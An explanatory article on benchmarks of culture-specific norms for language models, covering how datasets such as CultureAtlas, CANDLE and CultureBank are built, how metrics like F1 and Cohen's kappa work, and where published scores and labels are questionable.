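# Benchmarks of culture-specific norms: testing whether language models know what is customary in different societies

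## What a cultural norm is and how a benchmark tests knowledge of it

Benchmarks of culture-specific norms are test sets for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The items concern what people in a particular society do or think they ought to do, such as who pays for dinner or whether guests take off their shoes. Researchers give the items to a model and report how often its answers match answers they have reason to trust. The work belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and most of it dates from 2020 or later.

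Such knowledge can be very local. At Chinese New Year people give each other money in red envelopes, and who gives to whom varies within China. *Made in Macao*, a newspaper column (Lao-Phillips, 2018), describes two versions. In Guangdong province, Hong Kong and Macau, married couples give envelopes to unmarried relatives, friends and colleagues, and also to the security guards in their building and the waiters at restaurants they frequent. Around Beijing and Shanghai, parents give envelopes to their own children, on New Year's Eve only. The sum can also depend on the relationship. *A Guangdong guide to festive giving wins hearts* (Zheng and Zheng, 2026) reports a chart of Guangdong practice that runs from 100 yuan (about $14) for close blood relatives down to 5 yuan for neighbours.

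Liu (2017), in *Hongbao Economics*, agrees about Guangdong but says that recipients in the rest of China include the elderly, close friends and relatives who have not yet started work. Yao, in *Red envelopes*, a feature in a Shanghai newspaper, interviewed a 23-year-old who had to give to her nephews, nieces and grandparents because she had just started her first job. Yao adds that in other families a person starts giving only after marrying. Anyone who wants a single correct answer about Shanghai has to choose among these accounts or word the question loosely enough to fit them all.

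The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules don't have to be written down. People enforce them through social pressure, by correcting, gossiping about or shunning those who break them. Norms cover serious matters such as theft as well as minor ones such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. All human societies appear to have norms, but their content varies.

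A *norm assertion* is a sentence stating what is customary or expected in a named group, and it can be true or false. *No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents CultureAtlas, a benchmark mined from Wikipedia. It pairs the true assertion that married people in southern China give red envelopes to unmarried people with the false assertion that Chinese students give their teachers envelopes of handwritten thanks at the end of each term. A *culture-specific norm* holds in some societies and not in most others. Such a norm can be shared across national borders. For example, Singapore's National Library Board also describes married adults as the givers of red envelopes. The *gold label* is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct. *Annotators* are the people whom researchers pay or recruit to write, answer or check the items, and a *local annotator* comes from the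 society that the item is about.

### Doing, approving, knowing

Social psychologists distinguish a practice ("married people give envelopes") from an obligation ("married people should give envelopes"). In the usage followed by Liu and Lapinski (2024) in *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, a descriptive norm is a person's perception of how common a behaviour is in a group, and an injunctive norm is a person's perception of what others approve of. What people approve of can differ from what they do. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many Americans think is noble, though far fewer sign up as donors. Theorists disagree about which of the two a norm really is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some authors identify norms with recurrent patterns of behaviour and others with beliefs and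 expectations.

The difference between what people do and what they admire can make benchmark items hard to label. "Americans register as organ donors" is doubtful as a report of practice but fairly sound as a report of what people admire, so the gold label depends on which way the annotator reads it. Annotators also judge both kinds of norm by their own impressions, and an annotator's impression of what people in her country usually do may differ from what a count would find.

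Knowing a norm is also different from holding a value. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of work on culture in NLP, treats knowledge, values and norms as separate elements of a culture and describes values as beliefs about what is desirable, ranked by importance. A model can know that unmarried people in Hong Kong need not give red envelopes without having a view on whether they should, as the author of a foreign guidebook can. A high score on a norm benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model shares a society's values.

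A model's answers to direct questions are also weak evidence of its conduct, since they do not always match its behaviour in conversation, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, Hong Kong Talent Engage's government guide *Embrace Local Festivities* (2025) describes opening an envelope in front of the giver as impolite. A model might correctly mark that rule as true but, when a user asks for a story set in Hong Kong, write a scene in which a boy tears open an envelope from his aunt while she looks on fondly, an error that a true-or-false test would not detect.

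### Countries, languages and other stand-ins for culture

Researchers cannot sample a culture directly, so they use stand-ins that they can count. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that tried to define culture explicitly. Of these papers, 37 used a geographical region, usually a country, as a stand-in, 35 used a language, and 17 used both. A dataset's topic is also a stand-in, since a dataset about food or table manners ends up representing the whole way of life of the people it covers.

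Countries are the obvious way to divide cultures because they have clear borders and a researcher can easily establish which one an annotator comes from. But customs can vary within a country, so a question about who gives red envelopes in China has no single right answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north.

Labeling norms by province or city solves part of this problem but requires annotators from each one. These labels still hide differences between families, like those in Shanghai, and between classes, religions and generations.

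Language is an unreliable guide to which people share a custom. People in Texas, Lagos and Edinburgh all speak English, so readers cannot tell from the language alone whose customs a test written in English covers. Language seems to fit the envelope custom better, because Cantonese links Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, but Singapore shares a rule about envelopes with Hong Kong even though many Chinese Singaporeans have ancestral languages other than Cantonese.

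Ethnolinguistic groups, meaning peoples identified by shared ethnicity and language, divide people more finely than most countries do, and one group can live in several countries. They are hard to list. Fung and colleagues took theirs from an international table of language codes, which divides people only by language, so two communities with the same language and different religions count as one group. Caste tends to be left out as well. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to the Western debate about diversity and inclusion, which has determined which groups researchers think to study.

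### How to read a score

Many norm benchmarks ask for a verdict of true or false on each assertion. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label. *Precision* is the share of the model's "true" verdicts that are right, and *recall* is the share of the true items that the model finds. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

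The harmonic mean lies close to the lower of the two figures, so excellent precision cannot make up for dismal recall. Take a set of 100 assertions, of which 50 are true, and four ways of answering it:

| Way of answering | "True" verdicts | Of these, right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows most of the norms | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Says "true" only when very sure | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
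| Tosses a coin | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says "true" to everything | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The program in the last row returns the word "true" every time, so it finds all the true items and its recall is perfect. Half of its verdicts are right, so its precision is 0.50, and its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 1 / 1.50, or 0.67. It uses no knowledge of any society, yet it scores higher on F1 than the cautious model, which got 66 of the 100 verdicts right. Its F1 also rises with the share of true items. If that share is *p*, the program scores 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which is 0.89 on a set that is 80% true. Readers therefore need to know the share of true items to interpret an F1 score.

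On multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong options, or *distractors*, blind guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the *chance level*. Bad distractors let a model score higher without knowing the norm, even though the chance level is still 25%. If a model can rule out two distractors on each question because they would be absurd in any country, it can guess between the remaining two options and score 50% on average.

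All of these figures take the gold labels for granted. The usual check on the labels is *agreement between annotators*: several people judge the same items independently, and the researchers measure how often they concur. Raw agreement flatters, because people also agree by luck, so many researchers report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

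Suppose two annotators agree on 90 items out of 100. If each labels half the items true, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each labels 90 of the items true, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.44.

Annotators who disagree about a norm may both be right, whereas in most labelling work disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Two Shanghai annotators from the families that Yao describes would disagree about whether a first job makes a person a giver, and each would be right about their own family. Keeping only the majority's answer makes a divided custom look settled. High agreement can also mislead, because annotators with similar backgrounds may have the same gaps in their knowledge.

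### From American rules of thumb to five countries

Early norm collections drew largely on American sources. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used 104,000 everyday situations, of which 62,000 came from two Reddit forums where people confess or ask whether they behaved badly, 30,000 from a corpus of short stories and 12,000 from headlines of the American advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, phrased as if explaining how the world works to a five-year-old. Workers then labelled the resulting 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", for moral content, legality, cultural pressure and other attributes.

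Forbes and colleagues limited their scope to the English-speaking cultures of North America, and gave kissing on the cheek as an example of a greeting whose acceptability varies drastically with culture. But a rule of thumb consists only of an action and a judgment, and doesn't specify the society in which the judgment holds. One of the model answers in the instructions to workers was that it is usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops, which is of little relevance where nobody tips. Of the 137 workers, 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more and 89% were white. Even in this narrow pool, answers varied with background. When 50 workers each labelled the same 400 rules, women and city dwellers tended to estimate that more people would agree with a judgment.

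*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) appeared two years later and was one of the first probes to cover several countries. Annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya listed things that exist in all five countries but differ between them, such as the colour of a wedding dress. They turned these into sentences with a gap ("In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ...") and supplied the answers for the countries they knew. The researchers then surveyed 33 people and kept the answers that a majority supported. The resulting 3,125 prompts consist of 125 distinct questions, each in five wordings and five languages.

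A model had to fill the gap from a list containing the right answers for all five countries plus some distractors, so the task tested whether it could tell one country from another. A model may score "knives" above "chopsticks" simply because the word is more frequent in its training text. To correct for this, Yin and colleagues computed each candidate's log-probability with the country named in the sentence and without it, then subtracted the second from the first. The difference measured how much naming the country changed the candidate's score.

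Nearly all of the 11 models got between 30% and 40% right for each country, about 2 to 15 points better than random guessing, and the larger models were not reliably better than the smaller ones. Those models are far behind current ones, so the scores are of historical interest. The benchmark's design also has limits. It had 33 respondents across five countries, an average of fewer than seven per country. Some of the questions concern geography or regulations, which are not norms. Yin and colleagues wanted concepts that every country shares and avoided festival names and other local terms, so they could not have included a question about red envelopes at Chinese New Year.

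Later benchmarks cover far more societies, and they differ mainly in the evidence used to decide whether an assertion counts as true. Some researchers use text that people wrote for other purposes. For example, a program that searches newspapers might find the statement in the South China Morning Post's *In the red* that a married couple gives two packets, one from each spouse. Others use etiquette guides written for outsiders, such as *Hong Kong Culture* on the Australian educational website Cultural Atlas, where the editors advise that a nod or a smile is often thanks enough for holding a door. A third group has local people write the questions or answer them. A fourth uses population surveys, which put the same question to a large sample in each society and yield percentages. A survey of Shanghai could find what share of families expect a daughter to start giving envelopes with her first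 salary, whereas a true-or-false label can't show that families differ.

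## Norms extracted from Wikipedia

Existing text is the easiest evidence of norms to collect in bulk. Fung and colleagues built CultureAtlas from Wikipedia. They reasoned that its pages contain less noise than the web at large because editors argue over disputed wording until they find common ground. They also wanted to cover peoples and places where researchers struggle to recruit annotators. CultureAtlas treats an assertion as true if it comes from a Wikipedia page and passes a series of language-model filters.

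Norms extracted from Wikipedia are more likely to cover settled customs than disputed ones. Editors who disagree about who gives red envelopes in Shanghai may agree on a vague sentence or drop the point. They may also all live outside Shanghai.

### From page to assertion

For each country, the researchers downloaded pages on a fixed list of topics, including holidays, dining etiquette, dating and marriage, education and honorifics (respectful forms of address). They then followed links up to two "hops" from those pages. From a page on Chinese holidays, for example, the first hop leads to Chinese New Year and the second to red envelopes. They collected each page in both English and the culture's main language, because the two versions often contain different details, and translated the non-English text into English.

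Most sentences in an encyclopedia don't describe customs, so Fung and colleagues had a small language model sort them into "general assertion" and "specific fact or instance". They wanted to discard specific facts such as the number of Chinese universities in a 2020 ranking. About 52% of sentences passed as general assertions, which would leave roughly 470,000 of the original 907,000, but the next published count is 127,000. A second filter must have removed the rest. It may have been a question in the paper's appendix, which a model answers by classifying a sentence as a norm, a belief or ritual, history, politics or fact.

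Many of the remaining sentences made no sense alone because they began with "it" or "they" or relied on the previous sentence. The researchers used context from the same paragraph to rewrite them so that each made sense on its own.

In the last step, a language model answered questions about which country, province or city, ethnic group, religion, age group, gender, marital status and occupation each sentence mentioned or implied. For the sentence about red envelopes in southern China, the answers would include the country, the region and the marital status of givers and receivers. The model was told to answer "N/A" where a sentence implied nothing. The place names came from GeoNames, a geographical database, and the list of religions included only those with at least a million followers. Fung and colleagues list the questions but don't report how often the answers were right.

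| Stage | Count | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 41,000 | |
| Sentences on those pages | 907,000 | 22 per page |
| Sentences with general social or cultural knowledge | 127,000 | 14% |
| Sentences relevant to breaking a norm, with a profile | 21,000 | 17% |
| Assertions in the test set | 10,000 | random sample |

The researchers reserved everything outside the test set for training. They report that the whole collection covers 193 countries, 1,089 states or provinces, 10,436 cities and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, compared with 145 groups in CANDLE, an earlier collection mined from web pages. But the test set has only 10,000 assertions, which is fewer than the number of cities.

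The number of groups is also somewhat inflated. Fung and colleagues count 70 entries for the Hittites, 69 for the Etruscans and 62 for the Mycenaean Greeks, more than for the Javanese (58) or the Igbo (38). The first three groups disappeared in antiquity, so no local annotator could check a sentence about their customs. Esperanto, an invented language, has 36 entries. Other counts may result from shared spellings. The 112 entries for Notre, a little-known language of Benin, may include pages with the French word *notre*, as in Notre-Dame.

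### How the false assertions were made

Wikipedia supplies only true assertions, so Fung and colleagues had a language model generate false ones. They showed it a true assertion and asked it to "come up with norms that are not true" on the same topic. They then asked GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time, whether each generated assertion was absurd or very hard to believe, and discarded those that were. Without this step, a model could have rejected many of the false assertions by common sense, with no knowledge of the society. Finally, they searched the web for relevant pages and discarded any generated assertion that the pages supported.

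The published examples include several kinds of false assertion. Some reverse a real custom. In one, people in Macao give sums containing the number four for good luck, when in fact they avoid the number because it sounds like "death" in Cantonese. Others exaggerate, such as the claim that protocol requires the American flag on all buildings, public and private. A third group describes things that don't exist, such as Bhutanese "Khyenkhor Robes" woven with threads that monks have blessed. A model needs to know the custom to reject the Macao item, but it may be able to reject the robes just because the name never occurred in its training text. The prompts for *ScopeBench* (2026) use another method, in which a model presents a universal norm as specific to one country or a local norm as binding on everyone.

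The web check can mislabel real customs as false, because a search that finds no support for a custom doesn't prove that the custom is false. The risk is greatest for small peoples with few web pages about them, where the model could produce a real custom by luck and the search would still find nothing. But mistakes also seem to occur for cultures that are well covered on the web. One of the assertions published as false is that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney, which is an ordinary way to eat rice in parts of southern India. Another is that Malays greet each other with "Khabar". The usual greeting is "Apa khabar", so the assertion is false only because a word is missing.

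The false assertions may also be recognizable by their style. The true ones are derived from encyclopedia text, while a language model wrote the false ones, which often include a short explanation. In two false examples, students give their teachers envelopes "symbolizing respect and appreciation", and the flag flies "as a sign of respect and loyalty to the nation". A program could learn that such phrases usually indicate a false assertion without learning anything about customs. Training a simple classifier on wording alone would show how much this matters, but Fung and colleagues report no such control.

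### How reliable the labels are

Five people, who identified with regions or groups in countries such as the United States, China, Korea and India, checked samples from each step. They judged 49.5% of the original Wikipedia sentences to be correct norm assertions, and 93.2% after filtering and rewriting. They judged 81.1% of the invented assertions to be false as the model first wrote them, 90.1% after GPT-4 had removed the absurd ones, and 92.0% after the web check. The paper reports agreement of 0.79 between the judges but does not name the measure.

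The increase from 49.5% to 93.2% reflects more than improved accuracy. Judges had to rate a sentence as poor if it had an unclear pronoun or described something not specific to a culture, so a true sentence could fail and then pass after someone rewrote it.

The samples were also tiny, with ten random items for each step, according to Fung and colleagues. Five judges rating ten items would give 50 verdicts, so every pass rate should be a multiple of 2%, but four of the five published rates are not. Either the sample was larger than described or the averaging was more complicated. With 50 independent verdicts, a pass rate of 92% would be compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%. The range would be wider here because five verdicts on the same item are not independent. The 1.9-point improvement from the web check could easily be due to chance.

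The choice of annotators would have been a problem even with a larger sample. Someone who grew up in Seoul can tell whether a sentence about Botswana is clear and plausible, but probably not whether it is true. Plausibility is especially unhelpful for spotting the false assertions because GPT-4 had already removed the implausible ones. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are automatic and that competent annotators for so many peoples are extremely hard to find. They add that workers on many crowdsourcing platforms are mainly American or Western.

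### The scores from 2024

The researchers asked seven model versions to judge each assertion true or false, without examples or training on the task. Llama-2 is an open-weight model from Meta. Vicuna is a version of Llama trained further on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The labels 7B and 13B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores are useful mainly for judging the benchmark.

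Fung and colleagues do not state what share of the test set is true, and without it nobody can work out accuracy. If half the assertions are true, accuracy follows from precision and recall:

accuracy = ½ × (1 + recall × (2 × precision − 1) / precision)

The last column below uses this formula, and the last row is a program that returns "true" every time. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy if half are true |
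|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 95.8 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 93 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.4 | 81.2 | 73.7 | 71 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 63.6 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 71 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 84.2 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 67 |
| Llama-2-7B chat-HF | 75.1 | 28.2 | 41.0 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B chat-HF | 89.9 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 59 |
| Always "true" | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 50 |

On F1, only three of the seven models beat the program that always answers "true", two of them by 7 points or less. Three others score more than 10 points below it. Yet their accuracy suggests that all seven had some ability to tell true assertions from false ones. The low F1 scores came mostly from answering "true" too rarely. Llama-2-13B chat-HF identified only a fifth of the true assertions, but when it answered "true" it was right nine times out of ten.

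Fung and colleagues observe that larger models generally did better. This holds for the F1 scores of Vicuna and one version of Llama-2, but the advantage disappears on accuracy. Both sizes of Vicuna scored 71%, and the two Llama-2 chat models scored 66% and 67%. The larger models answered "true" more often, which raises F1.

These accuracies assume an even split between true and false items. A program that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of true items, so unless Llama-2-13B chat, with a precision of 63.6%, did worse than guessing, at most 63.6% of the test set is true. At that share, the "always true" program would reach an F1 of 77.8, higher than every model except ChatGPT.

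The paper also concludes that training on human feedback doesn't necessarily help, based on the "HF" rows in its table. The researchers took the suffix to mean that Meta had trained the model on human preferences. But in the names of Meta's released files, "-hf" marks the file format of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and all the Llama-2 chat models had preference training. If the researchers used those files, the table lists the same Llama-2-7B model twice, with F1 scores 15 points apart. Something like the wording of the prompt or the software that ran the model would then have caused the gap, and its size would be a reason to distrust small differences elsewhere in the table.

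The paper also splits the scores by how economically developed a society is. ChatGPT scored 93.6 for a "high-resource" group that includes the United States, China and Japan, and 92.1 for a "low-resource" group that includes Laos and Bhutan. Vicuna-13B's scores barely differed (74.5 and 74.3), while Llama-2-7B chat dropped from 59.8 to 33.5. The high-resource row for Llama-2-13B chat-HF contains a mistake. It lists both precision and recall as 91.8 but F1 as 28.3, when F1, their harmonic mean, should also be 91.8. The precision was probably typed twice, because if the precision and F1 are right, recall was about 16.7, close to that model's figures for the other groups.

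ChatGPT's score raises the opposite problem, because a better model could hardly score higher. Suppose 93.2% of the "true" labels and 92.0% of the "false" labels are right, as the human check indicates, and the set is evenly split. A person who knew every custom would disagree with the wrong labels and get an F1 of about 92.6, slightly below ChatGPT's 93.1. The estimate is rough, since the pass rates come from so few items and some sentences failed for being vague rather than false. Still, a model could score much higher than ChatGPT only by repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

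A high score may also partly reflect memorisation. Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, so a model's training data may contain the sentence behind a true assertion many times. Recognising that sentence shows only that the model knows what Wikipedia says about a society. Where Wikipedia is wrong or out of date, a model that has learned the correct norm from other sources loses points.

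### Norms that hold for everyone and norms that hold for some

The profiles in CultureAtlas distinguish norms for a whole country from norms for one province, religion or occupation. Fung and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's F1 on the two kinds. It scored 35.0 on assertions that apply regardless of location and 22.1 on those tied to a particular part of a country. The score also fell from 35.5 to 27.5 for ethnicity, from 35.0 to 17.9 for religion, from 33.6 to 13.7 for marital status and from 35.0 to 27.3 for occupation. The researchers conclude that models lack fine-grained cultural knowledge.

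That is plausible, since detailed customs appear in fewer texts, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. All ten scores are lower than the same model's overall scores of 56.1 for one version and 41.0 for the other. If a test set is split in two, the F1 for the whole set must lie between the F1 scores of the two parts, so a set whose parts score 35.0 and 22.1 cannot score 41.0 or 56.1 overall. The comparison must have used a different version of the model, a different prompt or a different selection of items.

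The ten scores can still be compared, but their meaning is uncertain without precision and recall. Llama-2-7B already tended not to answer "true". If extra detail made it answer "true" even less often, its F1 on the specific assertions would fall even if it could tell true from false equally well. The share of true items may also differ between the two kinds of assertion, which would change F1 on its own.

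The same model did better on education and holidays than on clothing and cuisine. Fung and colleagues suggest that education and holiday practices may be more universal, while clothing and food involve more local detail. If so, some of the assertions about education and holidays are not culture-specific norms, and a model can get them right by assuming that people behave much the same everywhere.

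### Facts among the norms

The test set is meant to contain assertions that help a person avoid breaking a norm, and some clearly do. One describes how people in India eat rice with their fingers, pushing it into the mouth with the thumb. Another gives the steps for drinking mate, the Argentine herbal tea: pour hot but not boiling water into the gourd, drink, and refill. A third explains that people in Botswana put the title "kgosi" before a chief's name. Vicuna-13B accepted the first and wrongly rejected the other two.

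Other published examples have little to do with manners. Vicuna-13B also lost points for rejecting assertions about traffic law (people in Barbados drive on the left) and grammar (personal pronouns in Shanghainese do not distinguish gender or case). Another item is the claim that Catalonia's language policies have a strong consensus behind them, a political judgment that many Catalans would dispute. Another, labelled false, concerns why North and South Korea have different vocabulary standards.

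That makes at least four of the 15 published examples. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the model's successes and errors, so the proportion in the full test set could be higher or lower. But all four passed filters meant to remove facts, history and politics. With such items in the test, a model can raise its score on social norms by recalling facts about geography and linguistics.

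*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes a similar complaint about cultural benchmarks in general. It argues that their questions tend to test encyclopedic knowledge about a country rather than what people there see as part of their culture, and that the scores do little to separate strong models. An encyclopedia is likely to produce questions of this kind because its contributors write down what is notable. Many everyday rules, such as how long a guest should stay after dinner, seem too obvious to the people who follow them to need an entry.

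### Later work with CultureAtlas

Researchers have since used CultureAtlas both as a source of information for models and as a test. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) used it as a source, combining 239,376 of its unique article summaries with three other datasets. For each question, a program searched the combined texts for the five most relevant and added them to the prompt of one of three models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini or OLMo 2 7B. In one variant, the model first checked whether each text was relevant.

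Even the best way of using the store did not significantly improve on the models' unaided answers to about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries, with results pooled across all three models. It did significantly improve judgments of whether characters in about 2,600 short stories had behaved acceptably. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that the retrieved texts often matched only the country or only the situation. For a question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, the variant with the relevance check retrieved only a general text on sport in the country.

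The sample entries also show that following links can lead far from customs. One describes Die PARTEI, a German political party that the editors of a satirical magazine founded in 2004. These entries summarize whole articles and were produced before the filters for norms were applied, so they reflect the raw collection more than the test set. About 19% of the entries concern the United States.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) returned to the true-or-false test in *CALM*. They added trained components to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. The components split the model's internal representation of a sentence into three parts: the content of the task, overt cultural terms such as titles and idioms, and subtler signals such as tone and indirectness. Training then makes the representations of sentences from the same culture more similar and those from different cultures less similar. Small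 specialised networks process the result. Finally, the system estimates which culture its draft answer fits and revises the answer once if there is a mismatch.

CALM reached an F1 of 89.1, with a precision of 93.6 and a recall of 87.7, although the harmonic mean of those two figures is 90.6. The discrepancy may be harmless, because the published scores are averages over ten runs, and an average F1 can be lower than the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall. It cannot be higher, however, and a version of CALM based on the model Gemma-3-27B has a published F1 of 84.6, above the maximum of 83.6 that its precision and recall allow.

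The comparison with other models is less up to date than it looks. Shen and colleagues describe CALM as comparable to GPT-4, but their "GPT-4" row exactly repeats the 2024 scores of ChatGPT. The rows for Llama-2 and Vicuna also come from the 2024 paper. CALM therefore scored 4 points below a ChatGPT model from 2024 or earlier. Unlike CALM, the open-weight models it beat had not been trained on the task.

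The results also don't show how much the added components contribute, because there is no score for Qwen3-32B without them. With the same design, F1 rose with the size of the underlying Qwen3 model, from 76.8 at 8 billion parameters to 81.2 at 14 billion and 89.1 at 32 billion, although Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to CALM's design and not to model size. Removing single components from the full system lowered the score by 1.3 to 9.0 points, so the finished system depends on them, but an ordinary Qwen3-32B with the same amount of training might have done as well.

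Training also makes the difference in style between true and false assertions a bigger concern. CALM's classifier learned from labelled examples, so it could have learned which phrases go with which label in CultureAtlas, while a model that answers without training could not. Testing the classifier on false assertions written by people would show how much of its score of 89.1 depends on recognising a language model's prose.

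## Norms gathered from web crawls, social media and language models

Blogs, travel sites and forums contain passing mentions of many everyday rules that encyclopedias leave out. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for norms in this kind of text, which is messier than Wikipedia but far more plentiful. Others have asked a language model to write the norms itself.

### Web crawls

In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) built a collection called CANDLE from a cleaned copy of much of the English-language web, with 365 million pages and about 8 billion sentences. They looked for statements about 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations.

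A program first finds sentences that name one of these groups, such as "Colombians" or "Buddhists". Hand-written grammatical rules then keep general statements, such as "Germans like their currywurst", and discard others, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". Next, a language model estimates how likely it is that "This text is about food" follows from the sentence, and does the same for drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. The program keeps a sentence if the probability is at least 0.5 for one of these topics, unless it is above 0.3 for an unwanted topic such as politics or business.

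Similar sentences about the same group and topic form a cluster, and GPT-3 summarizes each cluster in one sentence. For food in 196 countries, the 8 billion sentences were reduced first to 300 million that named a country, then to 13 million general statements, then to 769,000 statements about food, and finally to 8,800 clusters.

Many web pages contain remarks such as "Chinese food is good", which people make about every country. To rank these lower, Nguyen and colleagues scored each cluster for distinctiveness:

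distinctiveness = log (sentences in all clusters on the topic / sentences in clusters that make a similar claim about any country)

The program hides the countries' names before it compares claims. If the food clusters contain 200,000 sentences and 20,000 of them are in clusters about some country's food being good, the ratio of all sentences to matching ones is 10. If only 100 are in clusters about currywurst, the ratio is 2,000. The researchers rescaled the logarithm of this ratio to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it with three other scores: the size of the cluster, the share of nouns in its summary and how clearly its sentences fit the topic.

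None of the four scores measures whether a statement is true. A false belief that many websites repeat about a single country is both frequent and distinctive, so stereotypes can rank high. A real norm such as giving red envelopes scores lower because several societies share it.

The finished collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. Crowd workers rated samples of the summaries from 0 to 2. Plausibility averaged 1.50 for five large countries (the United States, China, India, Germany and France) but 1.25 in a sample from all 196. Most workers on the platform came from the United States or India, so they probably knew little about many of the other countries. Nguyen and colleagues encouraged workers who didn't recognise a custom to search the web, which was also the source of the claims.

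The researchers also asked GPT-3 to write its own statements about the same countries. These were as plausible as CANDLE's (1.26) but less distinctive (0.73 against 0.89). On clothing in China, GPT-3 wrote that people wear coats and scarves in winter, while CANDLE included a statement about the red dress of a traditional bride. GPT-3 then answered 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes. It got 77.0% right with no statements added to the prompt, 81.4% with two relevant statements from CANDLE and 75.4% with two of its own. The web pages thus supplied customs that GPT-3 did not mention on its own.

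### Social media

CANDLE and CultureAtlas state norms without qualification, although members of a society often disagree about them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to record this disagreement in *CultureBank*. They collected 720,000 English comments on TikTok videos from 2019 to 2023 with the hashtags "culturaldifference" and "cultureshock". Llama-2-70B extracted the group, the setting and the behaviour from each relevant comment, and noted whether the commenter treated the behaviour as normal. Another model summarised each set of at least five similar comments as a "descriptor". The method produced 11,754 descriptors from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit.

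Each descriptor has an agreement level, the share of its comments that affirm the behaviour. An optional step counts a negative statement, such as "Japanese people do not tip", as disagreement with its positive form, "Japanese people tip". The level is 0.8 for eating sweets only on Saturdays in Norway and 0.5 for the statement that Australians don't expect tips.

Most of these figures rest on very few comments. Of the 1,169 TikTok descriptors that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, 924 had 20 comments or fewer. If five people comment and four agree, the level is 0.8, but even if the commenters were a random sample of the society, the true share could be from about 28% to 99%. The instructions to the model also allowed only two values, 1 for a norm and 0 for a taboo, so behaviour that is acceptable but uncommon fits neither.

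The commenters are far from a random sample. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, people often post about a custom because it surprised or shocked them. Suppose a traveller writes that a waiter in Tokyo ran after her to return a tip. Her comment is good evidence of what happened to her and of a difference between Tokyo and her home, but weaker evidence of how many waiters would do the same. Travellers like her also have no reason to mention customs that the two places share. Migrants have seen more and have probably had neighbours correct a few of their mistakes, but they may describe their old country as it was when they left.

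CultureBank's descriptors record which group people are talking about but not where the commenters come from, so readers can't weigh these differences. The visitors' own conduct can even be recorded as a local custom. One published descriptor presents trying to tip as customary for restaurant customers in Japan, although tipping is "considered rude or unnecessary in Japanese culture". These customers are presumably tourists.

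Four annotators checked a sample of 200 descriptors. Because self-reports are hard to verify, the annotators judged whether related information existed online, not whether each descriptor was true. About 93% of the TikTok descriptors met this test. The descriptor about tipping in Japan would probably meet it too, since travel sites discuss the subject at length.

Shi and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the direct test, a model had to say whether most people in a group would agree with a behaviour, and the gold label was "yes" if the agreement level exceeded 0.5. The score was the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". GPT-3.5 scored 65.4, GPT-4 58.9, and four open-weight models between 34 and 45. The researchers describe the labels as highly unbalanced but don't give the shares. If 90% were "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would score 47, more than any of the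 four open-weight models.

In the other test, a fictional client asked for advice, for example about a first trip to Japan, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's reply implied the descriptor. All six models scored between 62 and 67. Nobody had established that the descriptors were true, so a model could lose points for lacking cultural knowledge or for giving accurate advice that differed from what the commenters had said.

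### Language models as the source

Asking a model for norms is much cheaper. For *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) spent $112 and less than five hours of computing to build MANGO, a collection of 167,396 statements from GPT-3.5. They gave the model either a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan, and asked for statements that contrast one culture with another. New concepts and cultures from the first round became prompts for the second. After filtering, they grouped about 508,000 statements into clusters and had GPT-3.5 summarise each cluster.

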